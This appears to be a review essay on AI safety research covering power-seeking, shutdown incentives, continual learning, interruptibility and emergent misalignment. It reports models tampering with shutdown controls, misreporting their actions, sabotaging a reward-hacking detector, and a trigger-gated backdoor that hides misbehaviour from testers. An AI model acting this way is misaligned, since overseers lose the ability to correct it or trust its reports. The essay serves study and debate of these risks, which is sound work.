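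"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if one action leads to options that include a copy of those another action offers, the first action is optimal under at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by how well the agent could do, on average, across different rewards. By this measure, keeping more options open usually gives the agent more power. Shutdown leaves the fewest options, because the agent can never leave that state.

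How far ahead an agent looks can change how often shutdown is its best choice. Suppose an agent can move to any of three states, one of which is shutdown, and the other two together lead to 99 states where it could stay permanently. If it cares only about the next step, shutdown is the best choice in a third of the possible ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. If it cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, it will choose the best of the 100 states where it could end up, which is shutdown in only one shuffle out of a hundred.

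The theorem's most general result about shutdown covers only that second agent, for which the long-run average is all that counts. Turner and colleagues also have results for every value of γ, but these require symmetries in the environment that they call "hard-to-satisfy". Turner, writing as TurnTrout, later explained on the Alignment Forum that "farsightedness" in these theorems means the discount factor, and that the theorems assume perfect planning. How many steps ahead an agent can compute is a separate matter. METR's time horizon is also different, since a model could have a week-long time horizon and still give no weight to anything that happens after its task is done.

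Turner and colleagues acknowledge other limits. In most real tasks, an agent sees only part of its surroundings, and trained agents are rarely optimal. The paper's count gives every shuffle equal weight, although developers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense.

### Long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, 2024), a policy paper in *Science*, argues that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, even when developers build them without reinforcement learning. Such an agent chooses plans by how well it expects them to serve a goal over a long period. If people might interrupt a plan, preventing the interruption raises the plan's expected value, as in the 100-step example.

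They also doubted that testing would reveal the problem, because an agent capable enough to gain from defeating human control may recognise a test and behave well until it ends. They therefore proposed that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and control the resources needed to build them.

The argument assumes that an agent selects its actions for their long-run results, that it can defeat the people overseeing it, and that its goal doesn't include leaving them in control. A penalty for disabling the stop control could remove the last assumption, but any fixed penalty stops working once the task is long enough. In the example, a penalty of 40 units makes disabling the control the worse choice again over 100 steps (58 units, against 63 for starting at once). Over 1,000 steps, disabling it is worth 958 units and starting at once is worth 100. The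 penalty therefore has to grow with the length of the task, or the agent has to treat human control as a constraint that no gain can outweigh.

### Whether trained models resemble optimal planners

Critics dispute both the inference that agents will seek power because it is useful and the way the argument describes agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that "power would help with many goals" is a much weaker claim than "many agents will pursue power", which is much weaker than "many agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity". Money is useful for nearly everything Thorstad wants, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare also matters to Thorstad.

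Thorstad also objects to the theorem's method of counting. If the shutdown state were replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave, the same method would imply that most rewards favour entering. If that correctly predicts what agents would do, designers have an easy way to retire a dangerous one. If it doesn't, because a sensible agent would see that all these states are effectively the same, then counting states isn't a good guide to how agents treat shutdown either. Counting also ignores where values come from. A person who helps an old lady across the road isn't lucky to have avoided robbing her, however many ways there are to harm her, because upbringing shapes people's values, just as training shapes an agent's.

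This objection works against the theorem as a forecast. Developers do not draw goals at random, so the share of shuffles in which shutdown is the worse option is not the probability that a trained agent will resist it. The objection is weaker against the 100-step example, which involves no counting and has an ordinary goal. That example needs an agent that maximises its total and cares about nothing else the action affects. Thorstad doubts that language models will be like this. When asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a question about an outrageous plan is weak evidence of what it does six hours into a task when an official procedure blocks its progress.

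Tarsney (2025) argues formally in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But the claim often has little predictive value, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which no agent in 2026 has.

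Experiments can test the more modest claim that agents break rules when doing so is useful. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a command line. In one, the agent had to finish some analyses before the machine it was using shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as tampering with the shutdown controls or taking another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

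Making the official procedure impossible raised the number of forbidden shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it 7.6 percentage points less often if it did not help with the task. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. Usefulness therefore seems to influence what these models do, as the theory assumes. But they mostly tried the official route first and turned to the shortcut when they got stuck, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against the user. The tasks were short, so the experiment cannot show whether shortcuts become more common as tasks get longer.

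Reinforcement learning is the stage of training most likely to turn a language model into something like an optimal planner, because it rewards results. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through that stage. A second model judged whether its answers to 76 prompts, on topics such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour, contained power-seeking reasoning. The share of answers that did was 25% before preference training and reinforcement learning, reached 46% early in reinforcement learning and ended at 12%.

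A steady push towards power-seeking would not produce that pattern. However, two judge models agreed on only 69% of the answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. This type of training rewards answers that a program can check, such as those in mathematics and code, and probably does not reward a model for staying in operation. We can therefore infer little from it about training on week-long tasks, where avoiding interruption could affect the reward.

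So current language models don't closely resemble the optimal planner that the theorems describe. They respond to what is immediately useful, and their failures on long tasks may look more like incoherence than steady pursuit of a wrong goal, which is the idea behind the "hot mess" study. How long this remains true depends partly on how developers train them.

### What late feedback hides

The simplest way to train an agent on long tasks is to reward the result, for instance with 1 if the finished program passes its tests and 0 if it does not. A run of 200 steps then produces a single number. If the run succeeds, training reinforces all 200 steps, including one in which the agent switched off a warning. If the run fails, training discourages the sensible steps along with the bad one. These effects should average out over many runs, because bad steps occur more often in failed runs, but this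 takes a great many runs when a bad step seldom affects the result.

Suppose an agent sometimes skips a backup, and this ruins one in fifty of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. If the agent normally succeeds half the time, skipping the backup lowers its success rate from 50% to 49%. Detecting that difference reliably from results alone would take about 39,000 runs with the backup and 39,000 without. A check immediately after the step would find the missing backup the first time. If the backup would only have mattered a month later, results at the end of the task can't show that it was missing, however many runs are compared.

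According to Zhao's analysis, as long as success falls with task length, evaluators cannot tell from final results alone whether early steps are harder in longer tasks, however many runs they record. To find out, they can record whether each run is still correct at one fixed checkpoint.

Mistakes in long tasks are hard for supervisors to catch and correct. If an agent reads a column of dollar amounts as euros at step 10 of a 200-step task, the next 190 steps build on that mistake, and correcting it at the end means redoing most of the work. The supervisor may not even learn of it, because people often judge a run by a summary the agent wrote. In the experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash described a transfer that nobody had authorised as "finance-approved". Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had avoided bypassing the platform's controls in a run where it had modified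 them. These mismatches don't prove that the models intended to deceive, but they would have misled a reader of the summary.

Late rewards also create the incentive in the 100-step example. When an agent's reward depends on results far in the future, training can favour early steps that are useful only for protecting that reward. A training method called MONA tries to prevent this by basing the reward for each step on an overseer's judgement of its expected merits, not on its later results. However, the agent may then not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise.

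### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face draw a broader conclusion from such problems. They rank systems on five levels by how much the model decides. At the first level, a program only prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between branches of a program. At the third, it picks which tools to use, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue with another step. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

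Mitchell and colleagues consider values such as accuracy, privacy and safety one at a time, and argue that risks to people grow with each level of control that users give up. An error that would only give a chatbot user a wrong answer can lead a multi-step agent to choose the wrong tool and then make further errors. Misplaced trust makes this worse because people stop checking. An attacker who hijacks an agent can use the information it leaks to find more victims. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that when users give up the most control, an agent's freedom to write and run code could let it override human control altogether. They recommend semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

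The paper reviews products and earlier research, and does not measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy. Its conclusion also depends on what "fully autonomous" means. The paper defines it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and few developers would defend an agent without any constraints. But its scale also applies the term to any system that creates and runs new code, which ordinary coding agents do routinely.

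A defender of autonomous agents can accept that risk rises with autonomy, other things being equal, and still reject the ban. The harm an agent can do also depends on what it can access and whether people can undo its actions, and agents usually differ in these respects. A coding agent that can write any code in a sealed environment, on a copy of the data, is probably safer than an agent limited to a fixed set of tools, one of which sends payments. Yet the five-level scale ranks the coding agent as riskier. Keeping a person involved does not always add much protection. Someone who has to approve 500 steps will soon approve them without reading, and would do more good by carefully reviewing the five that nobody can reverse.

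Some experimental evidence supports fixing an agent's surroundings instead of reducing its autonomy. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues added an official way to report that the approved procedure was blocked. Shortcuts fell from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18, and a plain reminder of the policy worked equally well. The sample is small, and 4 of 18 is still a high rate.

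This reply is convincing for agents that make mistakes but do not work against their limits. It is weaker for a general-purpose agent whose designers cannot list in advance which of its actions will be irreversible. It is weaker still for the capable long-term planners that Cohen and colleagues describe, which would have a reason to get around a sealed environment. The position paper *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own, which falls between a ban and no rule at all. That would address errors that build up over a long run, but because one payment can do more harm than a thousand file searches, a regulator would also have to consider what the actions are.

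## What changes when an agent keeps learning after release

Developers who test an agent before release assume that people will use the system they tested. This is nearly true for a model with fixed weights and no memory, and a failure rate estimated from random test runs will still hold a month later unless users give it different tasks. If the agent learns from its users during that month, the test result describes an earlier version of it.

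In the 2026 conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan warned that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume "a single static base model". *Learning to Discover at Test Time* noted in January 2026 that most AI systems remain static after release, but *Continual Learning in Transition*, an August 2026 survey, counts use after release among the stages at which models now adapt.

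### How a lesson gets stored

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), a survey, describes learning after release as a loop. The agent acts and receives feedback, such as an error message or a user's thanks. The agent, or the software around it, then proposes one or more updates based on what happened. A selection rule picks one or none. The software stores the chosen update, and the changed agent starts its next task.

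Suppose an agent books travel for a company. An employee who is late for a funeral asks for the quickest route, and thanks the agent for buying an expensive direct flight. The agent could record that this flight suited this person that day, that this person likes fast routes, or that employees in general like them. The thanks fit all three lessons. If the agent favours lessons that are more useful, it may well choose the third because it would apply to the most future bookings, even though one booking hardly supports it.

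Chen and colleagues describe how the same sentence, such as "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more", can have different effects depending on where it is stored. On a web page, it is an unverified claim. In the agent's memory, it is a preference that affects one person's bookings. In a shared workflow, it can affect everyone's bookings, and in a template for filling in payment details, it can decide what the company buys.

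The survey's main claim is that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely than the original situation justified. An update may make the information last longer, apply to more cases or carry more authority. A filter that looks for harmful content would probably let the travel sentence through at every stage. Chen and colleagues therefore separate permission to store information from permission to act on it. They also point out that success in one task is evidence that a lesson was useful there, but does not give the agent permission to apply it elsewhere.

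Chen and colleagues accept that many such cases are ordinary privilege escalation, in which something gains more access than anyone granted it. But an agent that learns can cause the escalation itself, by learning from its own successes, without an attacker. The survey presents the gradual drift that could result as a possible mechanism. Experiments are needed to show how often it happens, and some have found that agents become less safe as they accumulate ordinary experience.

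### Why a bad lesson is hard to remove

If the company notices the expensive flights, it can delete the note. But by then the agent may have turned the note into a rule for all bookings and written a script that sorts flights by duration. The rule and script may not mention the funeral or the employee, so a search for the original note could miss them. The agent could also relearn the preference from its own past bookings.

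Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers, most of which concern how harmful material gets into an agent's memory, when it takes effect and how to block it at that point. They found little evidence on repairing everything derived from a bad lesson, or on whether the repair holds once the agent resumes learning. They suggest this is partly because repair is harder to demonstrate than an attack. A researcher can prove that an attack works with one success, but proving that a repair works means checking every place from which the lesson might return, so blocking a single purchase is not enough.

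Companies may have unpublished repair procedures, but the published evidence gives little reason to assume that people can easily undo what an agent has learned.

### When approval decides what the agent learns

An agent can also get worse without storing anything false. Suppose that 5% of its answers flatter the user and the rest are frank. Users approve of 60% of the flattering answers and 55% of the frank ones. After each round of use, the developer retrains the agent so that each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its approval. The ratio of flattering to frank answers after *n* rounds is then

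(5/95) · (60/55)ⁿ

| Rounds | Flattering answers | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 55.3% |
| 10 | 11% | 55.6% |
| 20 | 23% | 56.2% |
| 34 | 50% | 57.5% |
| 50 | 80% | 59.0% |
| 68 | 95% | 59.8% |

The first round raises the share of flattering answers from 5% to 5.4%. A test of 3,000 answers could easily miss that increase, because chance alone moves the measured share by about as much. After 34 rounds, more than half of all answers are flattering. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who watches only approval sees steady improvement.

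The speed of updating matters a great deal. Thirty-four rounds take about five weeks at one update a day but eight and a half years at four new versions a year, and at the slower pace the developer can test each version against the original.

The example assumes that users' reactions never change and that nothing else in training discourages flattery. A developer who measures flattery separately can correct it, or withdraw the update, as OpenAI did with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

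### Agents that change their own users

The mix of users changes, partly because of the agent. Suppose the approval figures above are averages over two equally large groups. The first approves of 70% of flattering answers and 50% of frank ones, and the second approves of 50% and 60%. If the second group gets annoyed and leaves, the agent learns only from the group that prefers flattery. Starting again from 5%, the share of flattering answers would pass half after 9 rounds instead of 34.

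*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave the name "auto-induced distributional shift" to changes in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its readers more predictable. Readers can become more predictable because some leave or because those who remain change their interests. The shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

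Krueger and colleagues asked when a learning system will exploit such a shift. In one test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lost the agent half a point immediately but gained it a full point on the next step. They set the agent to maximize only its points on the current step, so it should never have cooperated. A basic learning algorithm behaved as intended.

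They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents now learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. The replacement step favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation, even though each learner was supposed to ignore the future.

In a simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues, a training method that made the recommender accurate sooner also shifted its readers' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were already more than 60% accurate, which suggests that the problem may not show up in weak systems. The simulation was designed so that articles change readers, so its results are evidence about learning methods, not about how easily real people change. Krueger and colleagues also tried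 moving the learners between copies of the environment so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news service.

A company that releases several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best user metrics is doing something similar by hand. Even if each version is designed to consider only the current conversation, the company could end up selecting the one that makes people depend on it.

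### Whose preferences should count

If an agent can change what people want, their later approval is weak evidence that it helped them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

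They model such cases with a user reward function that can change at each step, partly because of what the AI does. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into someone who enjoys them, so each later one scores +100. The total is positive by the third step, so a system that maximizes the total, scoring each step by Bob's preferences at the time, will choose to convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

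A shorter planning horizon removes that incentive but can create others. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, whereas one that looks further ahead may learn that clickbait drives readers away. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people. They also compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count and found problems with all of them. The table shows five of the eight.

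| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | It can pay to make the user easier to please |
| The user at the end | Any influence is fine if the user finally approves of it |
| The user at the start | The AI may hold people to wishes they have outgrown |
| The user as they would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help people improve on that path |
| Every possible version of the user, each of whom must be at least as well off as if the AI did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

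Recommenders trained on clicks roughly follow the first rule. Chatbots are usually trained by having people compare finished answers, which is closer to the second. Collecting new feedback may not help either, because once Bob is converted, he will sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories.

These small examples use chosen numbers. They show which behaviour a training objective would reward, though a real system might never discover that behaviour. An agent could also learn to influence people before release, by training with simulated users or paid raters, but learning during deployment lets it discover what works on the people it serves. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having settled whose preferences count.

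### Learning from being stopped

Interrupting an agent also affects what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in. Working outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner would still prefer it to fetch the boxes. By the same logic, an agent that expects a reward from something harmful could learn to disable its stop button.

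Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that learns its task as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends this idea to several agents and describes it as learning about the environment "without learning the interruption pattern".

Whether interruptions bias an agent depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the long-run value *Q* of each action in each situation. After every step, both move their estimate towards a target:

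- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest *Q* of any action available next)
- Sarsa: r + γ · (the *Q* of the action that the agent takes next)

Here *r* is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor. Suppose someone forces the robot to stop instead of taking its next action. Q-learning still updates using the best action the robot could have taken, so the stop doesn't lower its estimate. Sarsa updates using the forced stop, which lowers the estimated value of the robot's previous action. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

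The proof applies to a finite environment in which the agent can always return to any situation and keeps trying every action. The override must sometimes fail at first so that the agent can explore, and the bias disappears only in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is correct. If it isn't, an interruption may be the agent's best evidence that it is doing something wrong, and ignoring it would be a mistake.

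*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the prediction in a small simulated warehouse. The agent had to pass through a cell that stopped it half the time, unless it took a longer route to step on a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the actions it actually takes, learned to use the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, as the theory predicts. This result required a small change to the program so that Rainbow's updates recorded the forced action instead of the one it had proposed.

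An algorithm that disregards other people's overrides can also disregard its own future unreliability. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50, but most of its moves after drinking were random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated the value of the rest of the route as if it would walk straight to the gold. With Sarsa's update rule, the same agent learned to avoid the whisky.

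It is unclear how much of this applies to agents built on language models. Developers usually train them with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's choices directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible, and Leike and colleagues list them among the methods that are not safely interruptible by default. An agent that learns by writing notes uses neither formula. It might record that users tend to cancel long test runs, and then stop running the tests. This bias would be much like the robot's, although someone who read the notes could find it.

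### How an agent's goals might change

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers whether learning after release could change an agent's goals. It points out that during training, developers can remove exercises that reward cheating and add examples of good conduct. After release, an agent learns from whatever work people give it, and some of that work rewards bad habits. The post compares this with people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or better at manipulation when they work in sales. Users can also deliberately teach an agent bad behaviour, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

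Developers lose some control if an agent learns from work they didn't select. How far its character would shift is conjecture, and the comparison with people is only an analogy. Emergent misalignment gives some reason for concern because it shows that narrow training can have broad effects developers did not expect. The post suggests repeating some training in good character during deployment, perhaps daily, but nobody knows yet whether that would be enough.

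More speculatively, an agent might revise its values by thinking about them. Suppose an agent trained to be both helpful and honest finds that the two conflict, and concludes that honesty always comes first. If it has persistent memory, it can save this conclusion and build on it. Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for reinterpreting many values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Some people have extended their moral concern to animals in this way. The same process could lead to an extreme view, such as that killing everyone is justified because it would end all suffering.

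Agents might never reflect on their goals. They might think only about how to carry out a task, not whether it is worth doing, and the post acknowledges that several researchers disagree with its view. It argues that questioning a subgoal is a useful skill that could extend to larger goals, and that some developers encourage reflection. For example, Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will endorse its values after careful reflection. These are reasons to study the question, but they don't show how likely a harmful change is.

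The post also argues that values could spread between copies of an agent through shared memory. Part of this already happens, since several coding agents working on one project may read the same instruction file. Some chatbot personas have also spread indirectly, by persuading users to post prompts that recreate them. The post draws on Alex Mallen's argument that values aimed at gaining long-term influence would be especially likely to spread, because an agent that holds them has a reason to pass them on. Mallen's argument is conjecture, but it is much more certain that an ordinary mistake in shared memory can reach every copy that reads it.

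### Tests that go out of date

An agent that has worked in an office for six months has a memory that didn't exist when it was tested before release. Testers can write an artificial memory of the same size, but according to the post, they would struggle to reproduce how real events build on each other, such as a complaint in March that led to a new rule in April and an exception in June. They could instead retest the agent at intervals, which costs more.

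If a million people each have an agent with its own memory, the developer is responsible for a million slightly different systems. Testing a random sample would still give a fair estimate of how often they fail, but only for the period when the sample was taken, because the agents keep learning. Using the memories agents have stored from real users in these tests also raises privacy problems.

The timing of tests also matters. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a single score at the end of a long history is weak evidence, because it does not show when an ability appeared or whether the agent lost and regained it. Testing the same ability before a lesson, immediately afterwards and again after a later update gives stronger evidence, even if the whole test is short. The same should be true of a safety property, such as asking before deleting files.

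Some developers remove dangerous material from a model's training data so that the model never learns it. Learning after release can also weaken this precaution. According to the LessWrong post, a learning agent could acquire the same knowledge in use. Someone could supply it in small pieces that each seem harmless and so pass a filter. For now this is a prediction, because it requires an agent that learns from experience much better than today's agents do.

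### The case that experience makes agents safer

Learning after release could also fix faults that a static system would keep repeating. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. They would use "grounded" rewards, which come from the world, whereas people now often judge a model's answer before anyone knows its results. A health assistant could learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results.

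This would help with the flattery example, because an agent rewarded for the student's eventual mark has a reason to point out an essay's weak paragraphs, even though the student may enjoy hearing that it is excellent. Heart rates and exam marks can be gamed too, so Silver and Sutton propose that the user's feedback continually adjust which signals count and how much. A small amount of feedback could then steer a lot of learning and correct the reward when it turns out to be wrong.

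The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises two further claimed benefits. An agent in constant contact with the world could notice the unintended consequences of its actions and adjust. Some experiments, such as medical studies, also take time however clever the agent is, which would slow reckless progress.

Byrnes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), replied that the proposal does not explain how to make a powerful learner care about people. A capable enough agent whose top-level goal is good feedback can get it by helping the user, but also by deceiving or pressuring them. Work by Carroll and colleagues supports this objection, since feedback cannot reliably correct an agent that has influenced the person giving the feedback.

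The disagreement is mostly about future systems. Developers usually debug an agent by seeing it lie or cheat, changing the training and trying again. In the discussion below the post, Byrnes expected this method to keep working on models like those of 2025, but was concerned about later systems in which reinforcement learning is much more central. The method depends on people noticing the fault and still being able to correct it. Silver and Sutton's proposal is therefore most convincing where results are easy to check and mistakes are reversible, as with a language tutor, and least convincing for an agent that could hide its mistakes.

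The LessWrong post also lists some benefits. A developer could quickly retrain an agent that misbehaves in a new situation, without waiting for the next version. An honest agent that remembers its actions from last week could explain them better. If the agent stores its memories in plain language, people could monitor those too.

### Readable notes and opaque weights

How serious these risks are depends largely on the kind of update. The LessWrong post distinguishes updates by whether people can read them and whether they are bounded, meaning that the agent can move only so far from the version its developer tested. According to the post, every risk it describes is much more severe when updates are both unreadable and unbounded. Changes to the weights are often both. A text file used by a fixed model is usually readable and bounded, although a long enough file can change the model's behaviour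 considerably.

When an agent stores its lessons as separate notes, developers can test them one at a time. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) looks for harmful entries by freezing an agent's memory partway through a series of tasks, then comparing the agent's performance on later tasks with and without one entry. It runs each comparison five times. A developer can undo a change to the weights by restoring a saved copy, but this also discards everything useful the agent has learned since that copy was saved.

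Notes that people can read may still cause harm, and it's possible that nobody has read them. The note about fast flights is clear, but where the agent applies it makes it dangerous. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated summarising can also make it impossible to trace a rule to its source. Text is also easy to copy. The LessWrong post points out that if everything an agent has learned is in a few files, the agent could reproduce itself by giving those files to another model, without stealing any weights. The post still considers opaque shared memory the greater danger.

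Readable notes seem clearly safer for ordinary office work, and they may be good enough for it. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents with unbounded, unreadable updates unless competitors or open-source developers release some that work much better. Byrnes, whom the post quotes, argues that inventing whole new fields of knowledge would require changes to the weights, because a model cannot hold that much unfamiliar material in its context window. If he is right, developers will have the strongest reason to use opaque learning in research, where their own staff may find it hardest to judge whether the agent's conclusions are sound.

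## Experiments on how training for one task affects behaviour in others

Training can give a system a skill without giving it the goal its developers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over pits and monsters to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level.

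This was a case of goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct, because the agent earned points only for the coin, whereas in reward hacking the reward itself is wrong. But during training, getting the coin and running to the end took the same actions, so the agent earned the same points whichever goal it learned. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

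In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues reported a harmless version in a language model. They gave the model worked examples in which an assistant asked for the values of unknown variables before doing a sum. When a sum had no unknowns, the model still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?"

The CoinRun agent played only one game, so this failure can also occur in a narrow system. But to fix it, someone had to notice that the coin was always at the end of the level. The developer of a general-purpose agent would have to notice such coincidences across tasks that nobody has listed.

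### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Language models can also change in ways that have no obvious connection to the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small set of 6,000 exchanges in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, a second model graded about 20% of its answers as misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a user who was bored. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and used several other training datasets to look for its cause.

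| Training data | Misaligned answers to the unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | About 20% |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class | Almost none |
| Exchanges that teach the model to comply with harmful requests | Few, though the model accepts harmful requests much more often |

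The third row is the most informative because it has the same code as the first and only the user's request differs. Writing insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the effect. It seems to matter that the answers harm a user who trusted them, as a malicious assistant's would. The last row shows that emergent misalignment differs from an ordinary loss of safeguards.

In another version, the training answers were insecure only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase was present. A tester who did not know the phrase would probably have judged the model safe.

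A later version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. It reports that some models gave misaligned answers in up to half of cases. The effect also appeared in a model that had only learned to predict text, so it can occur without the training that turns such a model into an assistant.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

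One explanation is that the model learns what kind of character would give such answers, and then plays that character elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives evidence for this. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on text by or about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Training a misaligned model further on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

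Training on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

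The same group then tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but behave normally otherwise. They succeeded only by adding a penalty for changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to misbehave generally, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights. In this sense general misbehaviour was easier to learn, which may be why a narrow flaw in the data can have wide effects.

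No developer would knowingly train a product on thousands of examples of code with undisclosed security flaws, and even the model in the main experiment answered most questions normally. The experiments also mostly tested answers in conversation, not actions with tools. They show that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, but not whether the flaws that get into ordinary training are enough to cause it.

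### Cheating on coding tasks

Reward hacking is one such flaw, since developers accidentally reward cheating whenever a faulty test accepts it. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied its effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They first trained a model on ordinary text mixed with documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks on which those cheats worked.

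The model learned to cheat, as the researchers intended. At the same point in training, its scores also worsened on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour that they had neither trained nor asked for. When they asked the model about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in about half of its responses, planning to appear aligned while holding other aims. It was also willing to cooperate with imaginary attackers.

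In the most practical test, the model that had learned to cheat on programming exercises worked as a coding agent on a safety research project. Its task was to help build a detector for that kind of cheating, known as reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs, and its detectors were on average 65% as effective as those of a normal model.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried several countermeasures. Ordinary safety training, which rewards answers that people or other models judge to be good, only partly worked. The training used chat-like requests, and afterwards the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks. Safety training on a wider variety of situations worked better, as did preventing the cheating, for instance by penalising it whenever a monitor detected it.

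The most surprising remedy, known as inoculation prompting, was to add a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, or even helpful because it would reveal faults in them. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. This agrees with the security class result in Betley and colleagues' experiment, where the same code did no wider damage when the user had a good reason to want it. In both experiments the behaviour was acceptable in its context, which may be why it spread less to other situations.

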